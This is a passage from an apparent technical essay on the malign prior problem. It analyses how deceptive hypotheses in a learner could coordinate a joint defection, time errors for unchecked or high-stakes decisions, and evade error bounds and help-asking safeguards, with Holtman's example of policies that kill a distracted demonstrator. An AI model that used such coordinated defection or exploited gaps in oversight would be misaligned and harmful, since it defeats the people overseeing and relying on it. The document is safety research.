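Even so, they might not be able to learn enough. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't use it exactly, or exactly simulate anyone else using it. They therefore couldn't calculate exactly how much weight each party would have in a bargain. With a rough estimate, they might be able to identify a group with very high weight, but not to settle the shares of many groups with similar weights. A real learner would use a computable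 approximation, which powerful simulators could study, so this obstacle is greatest for the idealised learner.

### Choices that go together

A planner's decision theory also affects whether it joins. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects and treats whatever the action can't influence as fixed. Under some alternatives, it also considers what its choice reveals about the choices of similar agents.

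The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma between near-identical twins in separate rooms. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because neither twin can affect the other's choice. A twin who treats its own choice as evidence of the other's will cooperate, because the other is probably reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion. This is sometimes called superrationality.

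In the voting game with eighty hypotheses, let $p$ be the chance of success if a given hypothesis joins, and $p'$ the chance of success if it waits. Joining is worth $10p$. Waiting is worth 1 for the weight it keeps, plus 10 if the others succeed without it. It should therefore join if

$$10p>1+10p',\qquad\text{so}\qquad p-p'>0.1$$

The two kinds of planner calculate $p-p'$ differently. A causal planner counts only the effect of its own vote, which is at most 9.3 percentage points when the others decide independently, so it waits. A planner that expects most of the others to follow the same reasoning may conclude that all eighty will join if it does and none will if it doesn't, so $p-p'$ is 100 percentage points. For this planner, the result would be the same with 8,000 hypotheses.

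Correlated choice is less useful for wearing out the trusted person. If all 80 volunteer, nobody is left to benefit, so they would need a rule that gives them different roles, perhaps based on a digit in each program. If 40 volunteer and 40 wait, the average payoff is 5, compared with 1 if everyone waits. A planner would accept this rule if it evaluated it before knowing its role, but may want to back out if it already knows it must volunteer.

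Cohen had considered decision theories of this kind. As he understood them, they make an agent's cooperation depend logically on the cooperation of others, so they don't recommend helping free riders and cooperators indiscriminately. This is a serious obstacle to taking turns, because every surviving hypothesis benefits when queries are used up, whether or not it cooperated. Free riders also benefit from a vote, but the cooperators can succeed without them if they have enough weight. A cooperator's decision therefore depends on whether enough other hypotheses will join because of the same reasoning.

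So many may not act together. The correlation between their choices may extend only to close copies, which would need more than 62.5% of the deceptive weight to win an early vote by themselves. The correlation can also be negative, for example if some planners join only when they expect others to hold back. A planner must also know a good deal about how the others reason before it can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

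A broad class of hypotheses contains planners of every kind, as Cohen and Hubinger both observed when they described free riders and cooperators. Philosophers haven't settled which decision theory is correct, but the outcome depends more on how much weight each kind of planner has, and nobody has estimated that.

### How early defectors thin the group

Under weighted majority, a few hypotheses that defect too early aren't enough to spoil cooperation, although Cohen claimed that the mere existence of free riders would. The early defectors are outvoted and lose their weight, but the rest can still win later if enough of them remain.

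If $n$ of the eighty deceptive hypotheses are left, they and the honest one together have $n+20$ units of the original weight. A joint defection needs more than half of that, so more than $(n+20)/2$ deceptive hypotheses must join.

| Already gone | Still waiting | Needed to win | Share of those still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 51 | 64% |
| 20 | 60 | 41 | 68% |
| 40 | 40 | 31 | 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 26 | 87% |
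| 59 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| 60 | 20 | Impossible | None |

Early defections reduce the number of votes needed, but a larger share of the remaining deceptive hypotheses must then vote together. Once 60 of the 80 have gone, the other 20 can only tie with the honest hypothesis. In general, the deceptive hypotheses lose their majority when the share of their weight still waiting falls to $1/r$, where $r$ is the original ratio of deceptive to honest weight.

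How long this takes depends on how likely each hypothesis is to defect at a given step. Suppose each one still waiting has a 1% chance of defecting at any step, independently of the others. On average, the eighty will have shrunk to 20 after about 138 steps, or about 1,386 steps if the chance is 0.1%. A larger ratio adds surprisingly little time. Even if $r$ were $2^{100}$, a constant 1% loss per step would remove the majority after about 6,900 steps, only fifty times as long as in the running example.

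A constant loss rate probably overstates how many deceptive hypotheses would defect early, because the impatient ones leave first and the survivors are increasingly patient. If 25 of the 80 would never defect before the common moment, the group can't shrink below 25, and any 23 of those could still win the vote. The outcome then depends on whether the patient hypotheses together outweigh the honest one, regardless of how long they wait.

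A planner that expects many hypotheses to defect early has a reason to prefer that they defect together sooner, even if defecting together later would do more damage.

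## What error bounds guarantee against a group

Nobody can check in advance whether deceptive hypotheses would defect at the same moment, or whether doing so would benefit them. A proven limit on the learner's errors is therefore more useful if it holds however they behave. Several such limits exist, but a limit that holds for each deceptive hypothesis separately can fail for the group as a whole.

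### Small shifts add up

Suppose a learner predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses' probabilities. A hypothesis with 1% of the weight can move this average by at most one percentage point, but the eighty in the running example can move it by up to eighty points if they defect at the same moment.

The premise is true. Let $\xi(x)$ be the average probability of output $x$ over all hypotheses, and $\xi_{-d}(x)$ the average without hypothesis $d$, with the other weights rescaled to sum to 1. Then

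$$\xi(x)-\xi_{-d}(x)=w_d\,\big(d(x)-\xi_{-d}(x)\big)$$

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the shift is never larger than $w_d$.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because all the shifts can go in the same direction. Let $D(x)$ be the weighted average over the deceptive hypotheses alone, and $H(x)$ the average over all the others. The same algebra gives

$$\xi(x)-H(x)=W\,\big(D(x)-H(x)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\xi(x)-H(x)|\le W$$

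The correct limit is therefore the combined deceptive weight $W$, which is 80% in the running example. A joint defection reaches this limit by lowering the probability of the right output from 100% to 20%.

Testing hypotheses one at a time can hide a group's influence. Suppose eighty deceptive hypotheses have 1% of the weight each and the honest one has the remaining 20%. If only one defects, the right output has 99%, and deleting the defector raises it to 100%, a shift of one point. If all eighty defect, the right output has 20%, and deleting any one of them raises it only to 20/99, or about 20.2%. Each hypothesis therefore seems about a fifth as influential when the group determines the output.

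Showing that $W$ is below one in a million would guarantee that no group could move any prediction by more than a millionth, even with billions of members. A limit on each hypothesis's own weight gives no such guarantee, since a million hypotheses with a millionth each could hold all the weight. Even a small $W$ can matter when a decision is close. If the other hypotheses give the right output probability $p$, its average probability is certain to stay above one half only if $(1-W)p>0.5$. For a $W$ of 2%, $p$ must be above about 51%.

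### Treating the group as one hypothesis

The average $D$ is itself a hypothesis, because it gives probabilities for the next output after any history. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, define a Bayesian mixture as the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to a whole sequence. Applying this to the deceptive hypotheses alone gives

$$D(x_{1:n})=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{d} w_d\,d(x_{1:n})$$

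where $x_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ outputs and the weights are those at the start. A learner could replace all eighty deceptive hypotheses with $D$, give it their combined weight, and make exactly the same average predictions after any data. The posterior weight of $D$ always equals the sum of the weights its members would have had.

If all eighty defect together, $D$ assigns probability 0 to the right output, and one checked error eliminates it. If only one defects, $D$ still assigns the right output a probability of 98.75%, so it behaves like a single, slightly unsure hypothesis. $D$'s weight then falls only from 80% to about 79.8%.

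A safety theorem about the average therefore protects the learner against a joint defection if it covers $D$, however well the group's members coordinate. A theorem that covers only hypotheses weighing less than 5% covers each of the eighty but not $D$, so it gives no protection against a joint defection.

The replacement also works for a weighted vote among deterministic hypotheses, but not for rules that compare individual hypotheses. For example, a learner that follows the hypothesis with the most weight would follow $D$, which has 80%, but would follow the honest hypothesis if that 80% were split among eighty hypotheses.

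### Limits that depend only on the honest weight

Another approach is to ignore the deceptive hypotheses and use only the honest hypothesis's starting weight, $w$. Hutter's limit for weighted majority is of this kind. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight but never the honest hypothesis, so after $m$ errors

$$w\le 2^{-m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

In the running example, the error bound allows two errors. The proof doesn't depend on how many deceptive hypotheses there are or when they defect, so coordinating can't cause more errors than the bound allows.

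*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives a bound of $\log_2 K$ errors for $K$ equally weighted hypotheses. It adds that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant multiple of $\log K$ errors on every problem, if the run is long enough. A better way of combining predictions therefore can't remove the risk, at least for a learner that has to answer every time.

As the textbook notes, this voting method breaks down once every hypothesis has made an error. A more forgiving learner only halves a hypothesis's weight after each error, as in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025). Whenever such a learner errs, at least half of the total weight halves, so the total falls to three quarters or less. If the honest hypothesis itself makes $m$ errors, its weight falls to $w/2^m$. The learner's number of errors, $M$,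 then satisfies

$$\frac{w}{2^m}\le\left(\frac34\right)^M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac{m+\log_2(1/w)}{\log_2(4/3)}$$

With a weight of 20% on the honest hypothesis, this bound allows five errors if that hypothesis is never wrong and 29 if it is wrong ten times. Keeping hypotheses in the vote after they err also lets defectors try again. In the running example, the eighty could defect together and win by 80 to 20, and then by 40 to 20 after their weight is halved. A third attempt would tie.

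### A fixed budget of log loss

A learner that predicts with a Bayesian mixture has a similar limit on its total log loss. The log loss at one step is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to what happened. It is 0 if the learner was certain and right, and it grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0.

Since the mixture is a sum that includes the honest hypothesis, $\mu$, the probability it gives to any sequence is at least $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives. Taking logarithms,

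$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})\le \ln\frac{1}{w}-\ln\mu(x_{1:n})$$

The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the honest hypothesis's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. In the running example, the honest hypothesis has no loss, so the learner's total is at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

The deceptive hypotheses can spend this amount in eighty instalments or all at once:

$$-\ln\frac{99}{100}-\ln\frac{98}{99}-\dots-\ln\frac{20}{21}=\ln 5=-\ln\frac{20}{100}$$

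If the deceptive hypotheses defect separately, the learner loses about 0.010 at the first defection and about 0.049 at the last, but if they defect together, it loses the whole 1.61 in one step.

With a deterministic honest hypothesis, the loss at each step equals the rise in the logarithm of that hypothesis's weight, so its current weight determines how much more loss the other hypotheses can cause. After forty separate defections, the honest hypothesis holds a third of the weight, and the others have caused a loss of 0.51 and can still cause 1.10 more. If none of them has defected yet, they can still cause all the loss the bound allows, however long the learner has been accurate.

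The budget also explains why spreading out the defections causes more errors when the learner samples a hypothesis at every step. The learner's chance of an error at a step is $1-p$, which is never more than the log loss $-\ln p$ and is almost equal to it when $p$ is close to 1. Eighty small defections therefore cause 1.59 expected errors out of a possible 1.61, compared with only 0.8 for a single large one.

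Measured by squared error, a joint defection looks much worse than separate ones. Poland and Hutter restate Ray Solomonoff's theorem that the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most $\ln(1/w)$. In the running example, a joint defection produces a total of 1.28, while eighty separate defections together produce 0.08.

It follows that the expected number of steps at which a prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon$ equal to one half, this bound is about six steps in the running example. The theorem doesn't limit how late these errors can occur. Poland and Hutter note that the squared differences usually don't decrease steadily, so a large one can come very late.

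### Few errors can still do great harm

All these limits hold against a coordinated group, but they count errors or add up losses regardless of what each error does. Two wrong predictions in a million would be excellent for a weather forecast, but one could ruin an operation by a surgical robot. The limit for weighted majority rules out every error only if $w$, the honest hypothesis's weight, is above one half. If the deceptive hypotheses had $2^{100}$ times the honest one's weight, the limit would be 100 errors, which is small for such a large ratio, but each of those errors could do something irreversible.

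Counting errors can also understate a disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must choose between two unfamiliar actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Some standard measures of success compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. If it chooses the wrong action, every later action is equally bad, so by these measures it performs perfectly from then on.

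### The cost of following one hypothesis

A learner that always follows the heaviest surviving hypothesis has a much weaker guarantee. It makes at most one error for each other hypothesis at least as heavy as the honest one. If the honest hypothesis has weight $w$, there are at most $1/w-1$ of these, because the weights sum to at most 1.

The table compares the upper limits for a deterministic honest hypothesis.

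| Honest hypothesis's starting weight | Errors under weighted majority | Total log loss of a Bayesian mixture | Errors when following the heaviest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1% | 6 | 4.6 | 99 |
| One in a million | 19 | 13.8 | 999,999 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 100 | 69.3 | About $10^{30}$ |

Poland and Hutter prove that the expected total squared error is at most $1/w+\ln(1/w)$ for the variant that scores each possible output by its heaviest supporting hypothesis. This bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because hypotheses that depart from the truth one at a time produce a total squared error of about half of $1/w$.

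Poland and Hutter's later paper on the same method shows that a set of biased coins can also produce a total error of this order. The coins are less worrying because the error at each step shrinks steadily for a very long time. When hypotheses depart one at a time, the error at each step stays large for about $1/w$ steps, which Poland and Hutter call critical. Deceptive hypotheses that took turns defecting would produce this second pattern.

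### Why avoiding every error can take so many queries

If even one error is unacceptable, the learner needs to be able to decline to answer. Christiano describes a case that shows how burdensome this can be. There are $N$ hypotheses and $N$ risky decisions, and the bad hypotheses defect together at one decision and singly at the others. If the hypotheses have equal weight, $w$ is $1/N$.

Suppose $N=81$ and one checked error eliminates a hypothesis. If the dangerous decision comes tenth, the first nine queries have eliminated nine bad hypotheses, and the tenth eliminates the other 71. If it comes last, the learner has made 80 queries and no bad hypotheses are left. If every position is equally likely, the learner makes about 41 queries on average. Cohen pointed out that earlier eliminations make the decisions slightly different from one another, but he accepted the conclusion that the number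 of queries can grow in proportion to $1/w$.

The logarithm disappears because most queries here eliminate only one hypothesis, whereas an error under weighted majority eliminates at least half of the weight. The learner can't use fewer queries by following the majority whenever a single hypothesis disagrees, because this would work when the dissenter was a bad hypothesis but cause a catastrophic error the one time it was the honest one.

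*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) summarises earlier results on this trade-off between errors and requests for help, which it calls abstentions. For a finite set of $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, a learner that must never err may have to abstain up to $|\mathcal H|-1$ times. If it may err $k$ times, it needs at most $(k+1)|\mathcal H|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions. With 81 hypotheses, allowing one error reduces the limit on abstentions from 80 to 18.

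The learner can answer with the majority when fewer than nine hypotheses dissent, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least nine hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most eight times under this rule. If the majority is ever wrong, at most eight hypotheses are left, and the learner can abstain at every disagreement from then on. That adds at most seven abstentions, for a total of at most 15.

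A coordinated group can exploit this saving. If 80 of the 81 hypotheses defect together, the honest one is the only dissenter, so the learner follows the majority and makes its one permitted error. This rule works well if errors are accidental and all do about the same harm, but deceptive hypotheses would time the error for the decision where it does the most harm.

Noise further increases the number of queries needed. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) considers $K$ hypotheses that give probabilities, and a learner that may abstain from predicting. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the learner's predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the number of abstentions is at most a constant multiple of $(K/\varepsilon^2)\ln(K/\delta)$. This bound still grows with the number of hypotheses, and making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller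 multiplies it by a hundred.

Cohen expected most wrong hypotheses to fail early, so he estimated that the total number of queries would be logarithmic in the honest hypothesis's prior weight, plus an amount proportional to $r$, the ratio of deceptive to honest weight. That is a great improvement if $r$ is 4, but Christiano replied that a hundred-bit advantage for deceptive hypotheses would make the number of queries unworkable.

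The second amount would be much smaller if the deceptive hypotheses defected in groups, as Cohen expected many to do. If a tenth of the remaining deceptive weight defected at each query, about 658 queries would reduce a ratio of $2^{100}$ to below 1.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also study the case without realizability, in which the best hypothesis is wrong on up to $l$ examples. They show that for some finite sets of hypotheses, any learner that abstains only finitely often can be forced to make at least $l$ mistakes. So if even the honest hypothesis is sometimes wrong, queries may not be enough to rule out errors.

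### Decisions that give no feedback

The bounds on votes and mixtures assume that the learner sees the right answer after every step. A hypothesis loses no weight for a false prediction that nobody checks.

In the running example, all eighty deceptive hypotheses could defect at a thousand unchecked decisions and win every vote 80 to 20. If they predicted correctly at every checked decision, the learner's measured log loss would remain zero. The bounds would still be correct but would apply only to the checked decisions.

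A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that enough data should remove the influence of malign hypotheses, because the universal prior eventually predicts as well as any computable method. A reply argued that these hypotheses could keep their influence if some important decisions give no feedback and the hypotheses can recognise them, because they could then defect only on those decisions. The reply added that the problem would be unimportant if every important decision gave feedback and people had time to recover from a catastrophe.

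The reviewer agreed that feedback was more central to the problem, but thought it needn't arrive after each decision. The important condition is that people can tell which answer is right for every kind of decision that a malign hypothesis can recognise. If they can, they could include such decisions in the training data before relying on the learner. This would eliminate a hypothesis that defects whenever it sees a decision of that kind, but not one that can tell training from use.

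Random queries can restore a weaker limit. Plaut and colleagues take an algorithm designed for full feedback and run it only on the steps where the learner queries. If the learner makes an average of $k$ queries, spread at random over $T$ steps, the limit on expected errors rises by a factor of $T/k$.

With a million decisions and 10,000 expected checks, this factor is 100. In the running example, a group of 55 could defect at every decision until a check exposed it, after about 100 decisions on average. The other 25 could then do the same, for a total of about 200 wrong outputs instead of two. The checks work only if the hypotheses can't predict them, and they can predict that a decision won't be checked if nobody will ever learn its right answer.

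Feedback can also be incomplete. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of a sequence that repeats one unknown symbol forever. A predictor that sees the symbol knows it after one step. A predictor that learns only whether each guess was right may have to try every symbol, so with a thousand symbols it could make 999 errors.

### Learning when errors are irreversible

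Recent work combines a limit on the number of errors with a limit on the damage each error can do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and gets feedback only from its queries.

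Their first result is that if the rate of queries falls to zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

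For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the risky action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe each time. With 1,000 queries, the agent learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. The average risk is only 1 in 40,000, but these small risks add up, as they do with light hypotheses, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

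The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. The problem must also allow local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If the distance between two situations is $s$, the copied action is worse than the mentor's own choice by at most $Ls$, where $L$ is a constant.

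The agent normally follows an ordinary learning algorithm. It asks for help if the mentor has never been seen to take the proposed action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one. Any error it makes without asking therefore costs at most $L\varepsilon$. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most $R$ errors on average, Plaut and colleagues show that the total expected loss is at most

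$$L\,\varepsilon\,R$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ as the run gets longer makes this total approach zero while queries become rarer. The main theorem extends the result to an agent that also seeks reward in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps with queries falls to zero.

The query rate and the loss can fall extremely slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. With $n$ numbers and $T$ steps, the bounds on avoiding catastrophe are about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ queries and a loss of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 100 million steps with one number per situation, the agent would make queries at about 1% of steps and the loss would be about 0.01. With ten numbers, it would make queries at about 43% of steps and the loss would be about 0.43.

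These results cover the worst case over a whole class of policies, so coordination within the class can't break them, although they aren't stated in terms of deceptive hypotheses. The familiarity test helps even when all the hypotheses agree on a false output, because the agent still asks if the mentor has never taken that action in a similar situation. Learners that ask only when hypotheses disagree, including the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorems, don't have this protection.

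The protection depends on the measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues show that some assumption about similarity is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to make no errors at all, and they prove that it can't guarantee this even for some simple classes of policies. The later paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would wrongly treat the two spots as similar.

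A deceptive hypothesis would look for such a jump. In Holtman's thought experiment, the moment when the demonstrator is distracted might look like any other working day, and the fatal action might be one the demonstrator has often taken safely. The agent would then see nothing unfamiliar and wouldn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues require only that the agent can measure how far a situation is from earlier ones, but they acknowledge that this is "far from trivial". The measure also couldn't come from the hypotheses, since a deceptive one could make a dangerous situation look familiar.

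## Learners that ask for help when leading hypotheses disagree

Under a consensus rule, the learner asks for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. This rule needs no measure of similarity. A single honest hypothesis can stop a joint defection, but only while the learner still consults it, so the rule's safety depends on how the learner chooses which hypotheses to consult.

### The top set

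Cohen and colleagues rank the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest. The learner goes down the list, adding up the weights as it goes, and keeps a hypothesis if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total so far, its own weight included. The hypotheses it keeps form the top set:

$$\Big\{h_n:\ w(h_n\mid x_{<t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(h_m\mid x_{<t})\Big\}$$

where $h_n$ is the $n$-th heaviest hypothesis. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more hypotheses, but never more than $1/\alpha$ of them.

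In the running example, an $\alpha$ of 1% keeps all 81 hypotheses, because even the last deceptive one holds 1% of the total. An $\alpha$ of 2% keeps the honest hypothesis and thirty deceptive ones, and an $\alpha$ of 5% keeps only the honest hypothesis.

Lighter hypotheses can never push the honest one out of the top set, however many there are, because the sum for the honest hypothesis includes only its own weight and the weights of those ranked above it. Equally heavy or heavier ones can. If $S$ is the combined weight of the hypotheses ranked above the honest one, and $w_t$ is the honest one's current weight, it stays in the top set as long as

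$$S\le\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)w_t$$

Suppose, as in an earlier variant of the example, that the honest hypothesis has 1.2% of the weight and each of the eighty deceptive ones has about 1.235%. The deceptive ones together have about 82 times the weight of the honest one, so $\alpha$ must be no more than 1.2% for the top set to include the honest one. If $\alpha$ is 2%, the top set contains only about fifty deceptive hypotheses. If those fifty defect together, the learner acts on their false output without asking for help.

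### From disagreement to a query

The learner performs each possible action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. If the members disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner makes a query, asking the demonstrator to choose the action.

With deterministic hypotheses, any disagreement within the top set causes a query. If the eighty deceptive hypotheses in the running example defect together while the honest one is in the top set, the defectors assign probability 0 to the right output and the honest hypothesis assigns probability 0 to the wrong one. The minimum for both outputs is therefore 0, so the learner queries with probability 1.

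With probabilities, the learner may act or ask. The table shows an invented top set of three hypotheses.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | 70% | 30% |
| First deceptive hypothesis | 60% | 40% |
| Second deceptive hypothesis | 10% | 90% |
| Minimum | 10% | 30% |

The learner performs A itself 10% of the time and B 30% of the time, and queries the demonstrator the other 60%. The demonstrator chooses B in 30% of the queries, so the overall probability of B is $0.3+0.6\times0.3$, or 48%. The deceptive hypotheses have raised the probability of B above the demonstrator's 30%, even though the learner asked for help.

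The deceptive hypotheses can at most double the probability of an action at any one step. This is because the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the honest hypothesis gives it, and a query can add at most that same probability again. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore stays impossible. The deceptive hypotheses can repeat such shifts at later steps, but they risk losing weight each time the demonstrator answers.

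The learner updates only on the demonstrator's choices, so the honest hypothesis can leave the top set only after a query.

### The guarantee and its price

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the honest hypothesis starts with weight $w$, then

$$P(\text{the honest hypothesis is always in the top set})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

All the weights sum to 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the top set. The honest hypothesis can therefore drop out only if its weight falls below $\alpha$. The inverse of its weight never rises in expectation, so the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is 20% and $\alpha$ is 0.1%, the honest hypothesis stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 99.5%.

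The formula has no term for the deceptive hypotheses, so their number and timing don't affect the guarantee. Their combined weight matters only because a larger combined weight leaves less for the honest hypothesis and so requires a smaller $\alpha$.

A smaller $\alpha$ also means more queries. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a query at step $t$, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. The expected total of the cubed query probabilities satisfies

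$$\mathbb E\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Queries become rarer if the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, but the learner may still make infinitely many. For example, if the query probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, yet the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop querying.

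Since $\alpha$ must be below $w$, the bound grows at least in proportion to $1/w^4$. Under a length-based prior, each extra bit in the honest program multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness of their approach and don't know whether a better rate is possible. In the running example, with two actions and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the bound is 264 million queries, although 80 queries are enough to eliminate every deceptive hypothesis.

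They also prove that an event the demonstrator is very unlikely to cause remains unlikely when the learner acts, as long as the honest hypothesis stays in the top set and the environment doesn't react differently to the learner. This bound is also very loose. For a single step of the running example, it falls below 100% only if the demonstrator has a probability below about $10^{-279}$ of causing the event. The minimum rule alone shows that the probability can at most double in that step.

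In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked about keeping the risk of catastrophe within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's risk. Cohen hadn't proved anything that strong. His closest result had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the honest hypothesis's prior weight, but he was 75% confident that this weakness came from the proof and not the algorithm.

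### Ten billion policies

Koen Holtman worked out what the top set would do in his thought experiment, which has ten billion policies with equal prior weights. Every policy except the demonstrator's waits until the demonstrator is distracted and then kills them. Until the attack, all the policies predict the same actions, so their weights remain equal.

With an $\alpha$ of $10^{-4}$, the top set can hold only 10,000 policies. The learner breaks ties arbitrarily, so the demonstrator's policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, all 10,000 agree on the fatal action and the learner takes it. With an $\alpha$ below $10^{-10}$, the top set contains all ten billion policies. The demonstrator's policy then disagrees with the others, and the learner asks for help.

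The table also gives the theoretical guarantee and the query bound, assuming two possible actions. The bound applies directly to the number of queries here because the policies are deterministic and any disagreement always triggers a query.

| $\alpha$ | Policies in the top set | Chance that the honest one is included | Guarantee from the theorem | Upper limit on expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
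| $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | One in a million | None | $4.8\times10^{23}$ |
| $10^{-10}$ | All ten billion | Certain | None | $4.8\times10^{41}$ |
| $10^{-11}$ | All ten billion | Certain | At least 90% | $4.8\times10^{44}$ |
| $10^{-13}$ | All ten billion | Certain | At least 99.9% | $4.8\times10^{50}$ |

The actual number of queries would be far lower than the limit of $4.8\times10^{44}$, so the limit is useless as a forecast. One query eliminates all the deceptive policies if they attack at once. In the true worst case, they attack one at a time and the learner needs just under ten billion queries. Even that is impractical, because it would take more than 300 years at one query per second.

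Cohen replied that a small enough $\alpha$ makes it as likely as one wants that the honest policy always stays among the leading policies. However, setting $\alpha$ requires an estimate of the honest policy's weight. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below this weight, but say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. If the estimate is too high, the operators get no warning before the attack, because the deceptive policies keep agreeing and the learner makes few queries.

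Cohen also said that wrong policies will eventually lose their weight, but Holtman pointed out that this might happen too late. If the learner kills the demonstrator, later queries get no answer, which the learner records as a decision to do nothing. Only policies that predict inaction survive, so the learner ends up treating the demonstrator as someone who had always intended to die. Eliminating wrong policies helps only if the honest policy is still in the top set when the wrong ones first defect.

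### An experiment with restaurant recommendations

Cohen and colleagues tested their learner on a small simulated task. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each recommendation, the employee makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The probability of each "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With twelve such probabilities, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times as well as their own.

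With an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, the learner made an average of about 487 queries per run, or 1.5% of all steps, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. No client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation at only three steps in eight on average, and all the models agree at the others, so the learner asked for help at about 4% of the steps that needed a recommendation.

At step 1,000, for example, the models in the learner's top set assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to one combination of choices for the second client. The highest-weight model assigned it 22%, but the learner cautiously used the lowest estimate, 11%.

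If all the models start with equal weight, the query bound for this task is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the learner made far fewer queries than the theorem allows. But the experiment doesn't test protection against deception, because each model consists of twelve fixed probabilities and so can't behave well for a while and then defect, alone or with others.

### Bounding the group's weight instead

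Vanessa Kosoy's learner can make far fewer queries because it acts without full agreement when one output has a large enough lead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the required lead, which is an assumed upper limit on the combined prior weight of the deceptive hypotheses. Let $\delta$ be the assumed lower limit on the honest hypothesis's prior weight, below which the learner discards hypotheses. Because $\varepsilon$ limits the deceptive hypotheses' combined weight, they can't exceed it by coordinating.

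Kosoy estimates the number of queries as roughly proportional to

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

The learner makes a query only if the weights behind the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. While the surviving hypotheses have much more total weight than $\varepsilon$, the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates nearly half the weight. This is why the bound on the number of queries contains a logarithm. Once the surviving weight is close to $\varepsilon$, a query may eliminate only one hypothesis, but at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ hypotheses can be left.

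For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1% and $\delta$ be 0.001%. After 17 queries, the surviving hypotheses have at most 0.1008% of the original weight, so at most 100 remain. Eliminating the 99 wrong ones takes at most 99 more queries, or at most 116 in total. A learner that asked whenever any hypotheses above the same lower limit disagreed could need 99,999 queries.

The saving depends on knowing $\varepsilon$. In the running example, the deceptive hypotheses have a combined weight of 80%, so a joint defection would lead by 60 points. If the operators believed the combined weight was at most 50%, the learner would produce the false output. Under Cohen and colleagues' rule, the operators need to estimate only the honest hypothesis's weight, not the deceptive weight.

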